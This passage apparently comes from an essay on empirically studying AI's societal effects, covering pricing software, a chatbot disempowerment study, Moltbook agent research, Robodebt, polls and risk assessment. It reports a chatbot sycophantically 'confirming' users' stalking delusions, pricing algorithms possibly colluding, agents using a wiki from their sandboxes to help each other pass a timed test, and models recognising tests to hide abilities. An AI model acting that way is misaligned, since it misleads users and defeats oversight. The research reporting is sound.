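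Assad and colleagues had detailed price records but no list of the stations that had bought the software. They say the lack of such a list is a key reason nobody had done this kind of study before. They searched each station's record for structural breaks, which are sudden and lasting changes in behaviour, of the kind the software would produce, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. Most breaks occurred around the time the software became widely available. This supports the method, though some stations may have changed their behaviour for another reason.

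Comparing stations that bought the software with those that didn't could still mislead, because stations may have bought it in response to rising profits in their local market. Assad and colleagues therefore used decisions by the brands' headquarters. When a headquarters adopts the software, its stations become more likely to use it whatever their local conditions, so adoption that follows headquarters' decisions is less likely to reflect those conditions. This works only if headquarters didn't change something else that affected margins at the same time.

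Higher margins could mean that the software weakened competition, or only that it was good at predicting when drivers would pay more. The two explanations imply different results in different markets.

| | Station with no local rival | Two stations, one adopts | Two stations, both adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if the software only predicts demand better | Margins rise | The adopter's margins rise | Margins rise |
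| Expected if the software weakens competition | No change | Little or no change | Margins rise |
| What the study found | No increase | No increase | Margins rose |

Assad and colleagues found that adopting the software raised margins only at stations that had competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. Stations without competitors help test other explanations, because they have no competition to weaken. Better demand forecasts should have helped them too, as should most other improvements that headquarters might have introduced along with the software. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, conclude in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) that the software may have softened competition.

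How it did so is less clear. If both stations match each other's price cuts almost instantly, neither has much reason to cut. The programs might also have learned tacit collusion, as Q-learning programs have done in simulations, or stations might have coordinated through a common software supplier. These explanations are hard to tell apart using price records.

The increase appeared only when both rival stations adopted the software, so a regulator who tested it at one station and left the other alone would have found no harm to drivers. A trial that assigned the software to scattered individual stations could have missed much of the increase for the same reason that trials of individual feeds may miss their effects on politics. Assad and colleagues could detect it because they compared whole markets. Their comparison would still have missed any effect of the software that reached adopters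 and non-adopters equally, such as a change in wholesale prices or a government decision to regulate every station in Germany.

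## Records of chatbots and AI agents in use

Assad and colleagues could study pricing software without the petrol companies' help because petrol prices are public. Chatbot conversations are private, and the companies that run them hold the records. The first large-scale study of whether chatbots weaken people's control over their own lives, *Who's in Charge?*, therefore came from one of those companies, Anthropic, whose researchers wrote it with academics. Two of the paper's four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

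### A million and a half conversations

The researchers sampled 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models do nearly all the reading. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on several scales, each with the levels none, mild, moderate and severe.

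By the study's definition, people are disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, a chatbot could convince them that the forest is scrubland, push them into a judgement of its worth that isn't really theirs, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

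A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for such harm. They counted harm as actual only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user expressing regret about sending a message Claude had written.

| What the chatbot may distort | Example of severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.048 percent |
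| Value judgements | The user trusts only the chatbot on questions of right and wrong | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 0.018 percent |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

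In these conversations, Claude agreed too readily more often than it made things up, which it seldom did. In some of the worst cases, users described coincidences as proof that somebody was stalking them, Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users built a larger theory on each answer. This is a positive feedback loop with only two participants, and a tester who asked the model one question at a time could easily miss it.

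### What a low rate means

The researchers estimated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that have severe potential for distorted beliefs. More than a billion people now use AI. If each had one conversation a day and the same rate applied, there would be about 760,000 such conversations daily.

The number of people involved depends on how the severe conversations are distributed among users. If the same users had one every day, the total would be 760,000 people. If every conversation carried the same small risk, about 24 percent of daily users, or 240 million people, would have at least one severe conversation in a year. The study sampled conversations and did not follow users, so its data can't distinguish between these cases. Other companies' chatbots may also behave differently and attract different people.

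Classification errors matter a great deal when severe cases are so rare. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95 percent of the time, but a one-level error can still confuse moderate with severe. If Claude wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent, about two-thirds of the reported figure. Other errors lower the rate, because the first screening lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations and people who act on bad advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

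The study also has no comparison group. Friends, fortune tellers and internet forum users also tell people that their partners are toxic or that their suspicions are justified, but the researchers did not rate those conversations on the same scales. The figures therefore don't show whether people would have been better off without the chatbot.

### More common, and popular

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The rise continued over several months, so the new models can't fully explain it.

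A shift in subjects can't explain the rise either, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, and the kinds of conversation they rate may also have changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people complain about them, so emotional conversations make up more of the rated ones. The share of worrying conversations could then rise even if their number didn't.

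Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, even when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, probably because they hadn't noticed. They gave worse ratings than average to conversations in which they had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, often because they regretted it. A company that trained its models to earn high ratings could therefore unintentionally make them better at misleading people.

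Developers often use a preference model, a program that scores possible replies, to steer training. To test one, the researchers had Claude generate 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering replies and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. Claude then wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model picked the one it scored highest. Its picks were disempowering about as often as the replies in general, so it neither favored such replies, as users appeared to, nor selected against them.

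None of this measures whether people are losing collective influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which institutions that no longer need people stop serving them. This could happen even if everyone's beliefs remained accurate. A programmer who handed all of her coding to Claude and was delighted with the results would not count as disempowered, and the first screening would probably discard her conversations. Yet software development accounted for about 40 percent of use, and it is one area where AI could make workers less necessary.

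*Who's in Charge?* suggests how individuals' deference to AI could affect society as a whole. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people who work alone. If the people in those teams mostly defer to the AI, more and more of society's work will reflect values that its members don't hold. To test this, researchers would need records from companies and government offices to compare the teams' decisions with those of similar people working without AI.

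### A social network for AI agents

Moltbook, a website that opened in late January 2026, seemed to offer a public record of how AI agents behave with each other. It resembles Reddit, but agents post in themed communities, comment and vote while people watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a program that lets people set up an agent and describe its personality. Within days, the site carried debates about machine consciousness, announcements of a religion called Crustafarianism and declarations that humanity was obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity."

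The security company Wiz then found that Moltbook had left its database open. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but about 17,000 human accounts controlled them, and anybody could post as any agent. The Next Web reported in *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* that one dramatic viral post came from a person posting as an agent.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from human steering by looking at when they posted. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, at least four hours apart on Moltbook, so an agent left to itself should post fairly regularly. For each agent, Li calculated

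standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

and treated a result below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a result above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3 percent looked autonomous, 54.8 percent looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

Li also traced six viral themes to their earliest posts and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. The agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from instructions Moltbook gave them. After the security breach, the site went offline for about two days and owners had to reconnect their agents. Manifestos against humanity then fell from 0.43 to 0.06 percent of posts. Li takes this as evidence that people had been promoting them, although their popularity might have faded anyway.

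This is good reason to distrust the viral posts, but the timing method is much less reliable for counting autonomous agents. An agent that posted at a random half of its wake-ups would score about 0.71 with no human help. An agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours between posts and one of 44 hours, the length Li gives for the shutdown, would score 1.44 if the calculation included the shutdown. Li's estimate also changes with the period. In the week after the restart, between 39 and 48 percent of agents looked autonomous. The main check on the method was whether human-steered agents came back first after the shutdown, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of which agents did.

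### Whether the agents influenced each other

In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) compared eight months of AI agents' activity on Moltbook with activity on human platforms and found many of the same patterns. For example, a few posts got most of the attention, and interest in a post faded in a similar way. But upvotes rose more slowly with the size of a discussion on Moltbook. A discussion ten times as large got only about six times as many upvotes there, compared with roughly ten times as many on Reddit. The researchers tested four explanations, including posters' reputations and a tendency for arguments to attract replies but not votes, and ruled out all of them.

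They also had to remove a lot of spam. About half of the comments they had stored were on fewer than 1 percent of posts. Some patterns from the launch period later disappeared, so findings from the many studies that used only the first few weeks may not hold for later periods.

De Marzo and colleagues think that the agents, like people, follow majorities and gather around popular content. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether votes and comments change what an agent later posts, and found no effect. They took ten posts by an agent, picked out the ones with the most and the fewest votes, and found that its next ten posts were no more like the successful ones. Commenting on a post also didn't make an agent's later posts more like it, compared with a randomly chosen post from the same day.

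These findings are compatible, since an agent can join a crowded discussion without changing what it writes about afterwards. A lack of memory may explain why the agents didn't learn. Li, Li and Zhou list Moltbook's agents as having their own memories, but *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that the agents had long-term memory of their experiences. In the laboratory naming game, agents influenced each other through the records of past games in their prompts, and agents without such records would have little to learn from.

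Li, Han and colleagues nevertheless found a collective change in the 42 communities they followed over 100 days. The difference between communities' vocabularies grew by about a third on their measure. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 communities and less alike in eight. Agents that stayed for a long time did not change how they wrote. Instead, newcomers tended to join communities that already wrote as they did, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer.

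This resembles Schelling's model of segregation, in which neighbourhoods change because people move rather than because they change their minds. But on Moltbook, the agents' human owners may have done much of the sorting. An owner who tells an agent to care about cryptocurrency has largely decided which community it will join, and an owner who loses interest can switch the agent off. Better statistics may not be enough to separate sorting from influence. Cosma Shalizi, co-author of *AI as Social Technology*, proved with Andrew Thomas that in ordinary network data, members influencing each other generally can't be distinguished from similar members coming together.

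It's equally hard to tell which patterns are unique to machines. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of claims about identity on Moltbook, names the lack of a human comparison as its most important gap. A forum where people discuss AI might have produced similar results.

In June 2026, thousands of AI agents working on a timed test discovered that they could edit a small public wiki from inside their sandboxes, the closed environments in which they ran, and used it to help each other pass. Nobody had asked them to cooperate, and each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. The wiki preserved what they wrote and, unlike the data in the Moltbook studies, what each agent could see before writing. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, found that simple models of copying reproduced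 most of the group's structure, including how many agents gathered on each page and how they made up their names.

Other processes can produce such patterns, so the fit doesn't prove that every agent was copying. But the case shows that agents without memories can still build on each other's work if they can leave notes.

Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The Decoder reported that Meta valued Moltbook's registry, which ties verified agents to human owners, and that existing customers could keep using the site temporarily. The site was still receiving posts in early October, but comparing the two research teams' archives suggests that the rate had fallen from about 31,000 posts a day in the first 100 days to roughly 7,000 or 8,000 between May and October.

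### Chatbot words in human speech

Researchers can look for chatbots' influence on language without access to company records. They identify words that language models use more often than people do, then count those words in human writing or speech before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) applied this method to more than a million hours of speech. It found a rise in the spontaneous use of words typical of ChatGPT and concluded that people have adopted some of the model's vocabulary.

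With so much speech, even a tiny change is measurable. Suppose people used a word once in every 100,000 words, then began to use it 50% more often. At 150 words a minute, a speaker would say it one extra time in about 22 hours of talking. No listener would notice, but in a million hours of speech the word would occur about 135,000 times instead of 90,000.

In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared writing and speech in more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 talks from machine-learning conferences. Words typical of language models, such as "significant", became more common in both the abstracts and the talks, though the effect on speech was only beginning to appear.

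Such a rise could have several other explanations. Speakers, especially at conferences, may be reading from scripts or slides that a chatbot helped to write, which would show that they use AI but not that it has changed how they talk. Topics also change, and "significant" is an ordinary word in reports of experiments. Some words may already have been growing more common, and the models may have learned this trend from people. ChatGPT became available in so many countries at the same time that there is no obvious comparison group of similar speakers whom it did not reach.

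People who have never used a chatbot may still pick up its words from people who have. A comparison of users with non-users would then underestimate the chatbot's influence, because both groups would have changed.

The evidence bears only weakly on Kulveit and colleagues' claim that AI could come to shape culture, since people can pick up a word that chatbots overuse without adopting the opinions they express. Tracking these words across several generations of models would be more informative. If new models stopped using a word that older ones had overused, and people began to say it less often soon afterwards, a trend that had started among people would be a much less likely explanation.

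## Fieldwork, official inquiries and surveys

Ethnographers spend months or years among people who use algorithms, watching them and asking questions. They try to learn what a chatbot transcript can't show, such as what a user does at work the next morning. The algorithms are hard to study. Companies keep the code secret, most people couldn't read it, and even the engineers may not understand what a machine-learning system has learned. Some systems are also too big to read through, such as Google's internet services, which run on more than two billion lines of code.

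Christin (2020), in *The ethnographer and the algorithm*, suggests studying what people do with an algorithm instead of trying to look inside it. One way to do this, which Christin calls refraction, is to study how an algorithm's effects change when it enters an organisation, much as light bends when it passes from air into water. Christin did fieldwork in American and French newsrooms, where software showed in real time how many people were reading each article. Some journalists dismissed the numbers as "vanity metrics" and a form of market pressure, while others welcomed them as democratic feedback. These reactions, which testing the software would not have revealed, depended heavily on who was responsible for traffic, how prestigious the publication was and what the journalists thought of their readers.

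Researchers also compare institutions. Sarah Brayne and Christin compared police departments that used software to predict crime with courts that used scores to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. Both police and lawyers feared that the algorithms would monitor them, make their skills less valuable and eventually replace them. But police departments, which are rigidly hierarchical, applied the predictions more strictly than courts did, where judges and prosecutors have more independence and legal professionals often found the scores mysterious. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hierarchy, because the two kinds of software also did different jobs.

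Kulveit and colleagues want to track the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make. This is hard to measure from records alone. A judge who ignores a score and a police officer who follows one may both be recorded as making a human decision with the help of software, so someone has to watch them work to learn the difference.

Triangulation means using algorithms to do fieldwork. For a study of YouTube channels that cover quarrels between online celebrities, Christin and Rebecca Lewis contacted all the relevant creators whom the platforms recommended to them. They also searched forums. Recommendations alone would tend to miss creators whom the algorithm rarely recommended. The creators also used the researchers for their own purposes. One recorded an interview and asked to post it, apparently to draw attention away from a racism scandal.

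Christin concedes that technology companies rarely let ethnographers in, so fieldwork is weakest inside the companies that build the systems. She argues that even highly automated systems have people who design, maintain and repair them. That argument was reasonable in 2020, but AI agents that work for hours by themselves leave an ethnographer fewer people to observe.

### Five minutes on Wikipedia

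Wikipedia publishes the code of its bots and people still struggle with them, so secrecy can't be the whole problem. In *Beyond opening up the black box*, Geiger (2017) describes this from experience, having edited Wikipedia since 2004 and run a bot there.

At 9:43 on the morning of 9 August 2013, during a Wikipedia conference in Hong Kong, Geiger started a short article about saveMLAK, a website that coordinated help after Japan's 2011 earthquake. The website's founder was giving the keynote speech. Four minutes later, another editor used a semi-automated tool to nominate the article for "speedy deletion". Geiger knew which tag to use to request more time, but an administrator had deleted the article before the request went through at 9:48. Geiger complained on Twitter, one of the many administrators in the hall saw the post, and the article was back at 9:51.

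As a safeguard, an administrator may delete an article only after somebody else has judged and nominated it. Two people judged this article, and it still lasted only five minutes. It was saved because someone knew the procedure and was sitting in a room full of administrators. Reading the bots' code would not have saved it. A newcomer would have seen a red notice and then an error message, and might well have given up.

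Of the newcomers to Wikipedia who made good contributions between 2003 and 2006, 25 to 35 percent were still editing two months later. After the automated tools spread around 2007, the figure fell to about 10 percent, and by 2010 it was 5 percent. The timing is consistent with the tools driving newcomers away, but Wikipedia was also becoming stricter in those years and had fewer easy subjects left to cover. Geiger's explanation is that the tools helped experienced editors run more complicated procedures, and that newcomers find these procedures difficult.

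This is a small version of something Kulveit and colleagues worry about. The public kept the right to edit Wikipedia, but using that right came to require knowledge that few people had. The experienced editors still controlled the bots, though, and could have changed them. A reader can't tell from one insider's story how often such things happen, but Geiger says that this kind of deletion took place hundreds of times a month.

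### How Robodebt created false debts

Official inquiries can compel people to give evidence, whereas ethnographers need permission to observe. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme investigated how and why the Australian government built a system that demanded money from welfare recipients who often owed nothing, and who built it. The government gave the commission more than 958,000 documents and 115 witnesses testified, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

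The scheme looked for overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11 and relied heavily on a method called income averaging, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) explains. In outline, it worked like this:

1. A computer compared the income that a person had reported to the benefits agency with the tax office's records.
2. If the two didn't match, the agency asked the person to explain the difference.
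3. If the person didn't reply or couldn't find the old payslips, the computer divided the tax office's figure evenly between the fortnights it covered.
4. It worked out the benefit due for each fortnight from this average, and the agency demanded the difference.

Australia pays these benefits fortnightly, and each payment depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Suppose, with invented figures, that somebody with no earnings gets A$500, and the payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and correctly claims A$500 each time, or A$6,500 in total. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing for the rest of the year.

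She earned A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income she would have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. The computer therefore calculates that she should have received A$650 during her 13 fortnights out of work, and she gets a demand for A$5,850 although she owes nothing.

The rule gives the right answer for anyone who earns the same amount every fortnight, so a test on people with steady jobs would have found no errors. The errors affected people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

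Mortgage Business reported that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, or about A$4,000 each. According to The New Daily (2023), it collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

The government's own lawyers had doubted that averaging was legal before the scheme began, and the commission heard that officials ignored such advice. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous tribunal decisions against averaging and several inquiries by oversight agencies, none of which stopped it. Each tribunal decision settled only one person's debt, so if the agency didn't appeal, it could keep using the method on everyone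 else.

The oversight bodies were also weak. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the commission's report was damning about the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner. Ministers were pressing for savings, and Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, found it remarkable how far public servants had gone to oblige them.

So there was negative feedback, but it was slow. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, yet the scheme continued for almost three more years. If the debts built up at a steady rate, about two-thirds of them came after 2016. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. In 2020, the government agreed to a settlement of A$1.2 billion and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero.

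Robodebt used simple arithmetic and learned nothing from data, so it was not AI in the modern sense. A good language model might have noticed that the woman's earnings all came in one half of the year, though it could also have written her a more convincing letter. The lessons that carry over to AI are about how the organisation used the system. Automation applied one error to hundreds of thousands of people before anybody with the power to stop it had to act. Individuals also had to prove the computer wrong, and they could win their cases without changing the rule. A government that used a far more capable system in this way could repeat the failure.

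Robodebt offers much less support for the later steps of the catastrophe scenarios. A court ruling eventually stopped the scheme, under the same government that had created it, and victims won a settlement. That fits Kasirzadeh's claim that AI will cause many serious but limited harms. It is also some evidence that societies can recover from such harms, though recovery is easier in a state that still depends on human judges and officials.

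The Robodebt royal commission also doesn't show how often automation goes this badly wrong, because governments don't hold royal commissions into benefits systems that work. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* makes clear that the inquiry was an election promise by the party that defeated the government responsible for the scheme. The documents would be just as damaging whoever had asked for them, but governments are more willing to investigate their opponents' failures than their own. The most useful comparison would be with similar schemes that officials cancelled after the first few complaints, but few of those are documented as fully as Robodebt is in the commission's 900-page report.

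### Whether extinction stories distract people

Some critics think that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms like Robodebt. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments, run in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions. Some people's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, others' were about present problems such as bias and misinformation, and others' were about AI's benefits. A control group read none. (ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that they differed in content but not in tone.)

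The extinction headlines slightly raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people's rating of AI's ability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points, perhaps because any bad news about AI makes people think worse of it.

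One result suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Participants in every group remained more worried about present harms than about extinction.

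This is good evidence that reading a few headlines about one danger doesn't make people worry less about others. The critics' more serious complaint is about ministers, editors and research funders, who have limited time and money. A survey participant can give two dangers a high score without choosing between them, but a regulator with ten inspectors can't send all ten to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments don't settle how warnings affect funding, political agendas and regulators' attention.

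### Votes against data centres

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults that the AP-NORC Center took in late September 2026. Sixty-four percent of respondents, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

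Respondents did not clearly favor either party on AI. When asked which would handle it better, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent chose the Republicans, and 39 percent trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that even leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but President Trump opposed one because he feared that China would gain an advantage.

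On 3 November, voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that voters favoured restrictions or bans in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and several of its towns banned data centres outright. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Some of the other measures, including several in Illinois, were only advisory. The places that voted were not typical, since towns without a dispute over a data centre have little reason to hold a vote.

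The reported motives were mostly local. Trapnell lists electricity and water use, land and noise. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure, but alongside electricity costs and local control. Someone who voted against a data center because of noise may not object to the chatbot it runs.

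Local bans have had little effect, though, and for a sociologist who expects harm to provoke resistance, the effect matters more than the motive. In September, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that local restrictions covered about 20 gigawatts of planned data centres (a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor) but would delay only about 1.5 gigawatts. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, repeated that figure just before the election and judged that it was still accurate. They also found that construction had already begun on about three-quarters of the capacity due in the 20 leading states in 2027.

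State governments could do much more. Texas accounts for almost 30 percent of the capacity that Barkin and colleagues expect the United States to add in 2028. It froze some environmental permits in September, under a Republican governor. Its voters then elected a Democrat, Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium until the legislature passed new rules. Barkin and colleagues calculated that such a moratorium could last eight months to nearly a year.

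ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that, of 34 winning candidates for governor counted by one monitoring group, 32 wanted tighter rules on data centres and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. Data centres were not a top issue for most voters, but candidates responded to the opposition. David Crowley, the next governor of Wisconsin, first opposed a moratorium, then came to support one under pressure from his Republican opponent.

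These votes are therefore negative feedback on data centre construction, weak from towns and possibly strong from states. They are much weaker evidence of feedback on AI itself. A company that can't build in Ohio may build in another state or country, and even a national shortage of computing power would only slow AI down, not determine who controls the systems or which jobs they replace. Still, early resistance has to start with complaints like these.

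Companies are already trying to remove the local grievances. Some developers have offered credits toward household electricity bills, and two days after the election OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds. If towns with lower bills and quieter cooling systems begin to welcome data centres, the opposition was mostly about the buildings, but if they keep voting against them, it will be harder to argue that the voters of November 2026 objected only to local problems such as noise.

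## What the approach changes in risk assessment

Developers, regulators and a few outside evaluators inspect AI models, and they mostly test one model or study one company at a time. Voters can't inspect the models, though they can keep the data centres that run them out of their town.

### How assessors judge advanced AI

AI companies assess risk mainly with capability thresholds and safety cases. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help somebody make a biological weapon, at which a company has promised to add safeguards. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

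Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* uses thresholds and builds its argument much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend, rests on eight numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The numbering helps critics pick out the weakest claim. A sociologist would probably pick the seventh, that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, because a safety case only covers the routes to harm that its writers have thought of.

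Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a more serious disclosure was that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic ran its contractors' chats without the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Testing the model and its filters would not have revealed this, because the fault was in how the company used the filters.

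Some outside evaluators have begun to study whole companies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A company is a larger unit than one model, but still much smaller than a society.

In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to meet their duties under the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that these can include harm to democratic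 processes, and that developers must write real-world scenarios of how each risk could arise.

The Code therefore allows for sociological analysis. But companies that sign its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), accept that it concerns providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models "and not AI systems". Each developer is responsible for its own model, so none has to assess how all the models together might affect an election.

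The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies loss of control as a malfunction. It has a separate heading for systemic risks, which covers AI's effects on jobs and on people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Gradual disempowerment does not fit neatly under either heading, because people could lose control through the labour market without any AI system malfunctioning.

Most risks raise some questions about the model and others about society.

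| Risk | A question about one model | A question about society |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | How far does a conversation with it move someone's opinion? | What happens to an election when every campaign uses such models? |
| Loss of control | Can it evade the software that monitors it? | Could the organisations that depend on it afford to switch it off? |
| Cyberattack | Can it break into a well-defended network? | How many hospitals and banks share the same weak software, and how fast can they repair it? |
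| Loss of work | Which tasks can it do? | Who adopts it, and do the people it replaces keep any bargaining power? |

The questions about models are not necessarily easy to answer, and a threshold that looks precise on paper may be hard to apply. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models more often recognise when they are in a test, which could hide dangerous abilities until after release.

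### What a sociological assessment adds

The most basic addition is a count of how many people a system reaches. Suppose a developer halves the rate at which its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice while the number of conversations triples. The model is safer by any test of single conversations, but the total number of dangerous answers has risen by half. Several companies could also each stay just below a limit while together exposing the public to several times the harm that any one of them assessed. To detect this, an assessor needs usage figures from all the companies as well as test scores.

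Assessing the risk of correlated failure requires counting the institutions that depend on each system. An assessor would ask which hospitals, banks and ministries would fail on the same day if one provider's update went wrong, and how long they would need to switch to another provider. Even after they switched, the new provider's model might make many of the same mistakes because of algorithmic monoculture.

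Assessments can also suffer from correlated errors. In Anthropic's August report, the company's own model, Claude, reviews the report's misalignment argument. Claude may notice things that tired human reviewers miss, but if it shares a blind spot with the models under assessment, its approval adds little assurance.

A test before release also records how people and institutions respond to a model at that moment, and those responses will change afterwards. For example, if chatbots make job applications easy to write, people send more of them. Employers then install AI filters that reject more applicants, and applicants respond by sending even more applications. The writing tool and the filter could both pass their tests while hiring got worse for everybody. An assessor who expected this feedback loop would track the number of applications per vacancy and try to estimate how much each round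 of the loop amplifies the next.

Institutions' capacity to correct errors may matter most for the gradual scenarios. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a benefits office makes 1,000 decisions a month and gets 10 percent of them wrong. Its appeals staff can correct 120 mistakes a month, so they keep up with the 100 that occur. The office then buys an AI system that gets only 2 percent of its decisions wrong but makes 20,000 a month. It therefore makes 400 mistakes a month, and the number of people waiting for a correction grows by 280 every month.

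A model-level evaluation would correctly show a large improvement in accuracy. A system-level evaluation would compare the rate of errors with the rate of corrections and check whether correcting one case changes the rule that produced the error. In the Robodebt scheme, correcting a case did not change the rule.

### When an assessment changes the risk

Risk assessments are forecasts, and forecasts can change what they describe. An assessment might attract investors, alarm the public or make rivals speed up. It therefore matters who writes it and what the writer leaves out, as a dispute over Anthropic's August report illustrates.

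In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that Anthropic let METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

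The public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers who are told that the figure is about two, and possibly more, will draw a different conclusion from those told that it is not yet two. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

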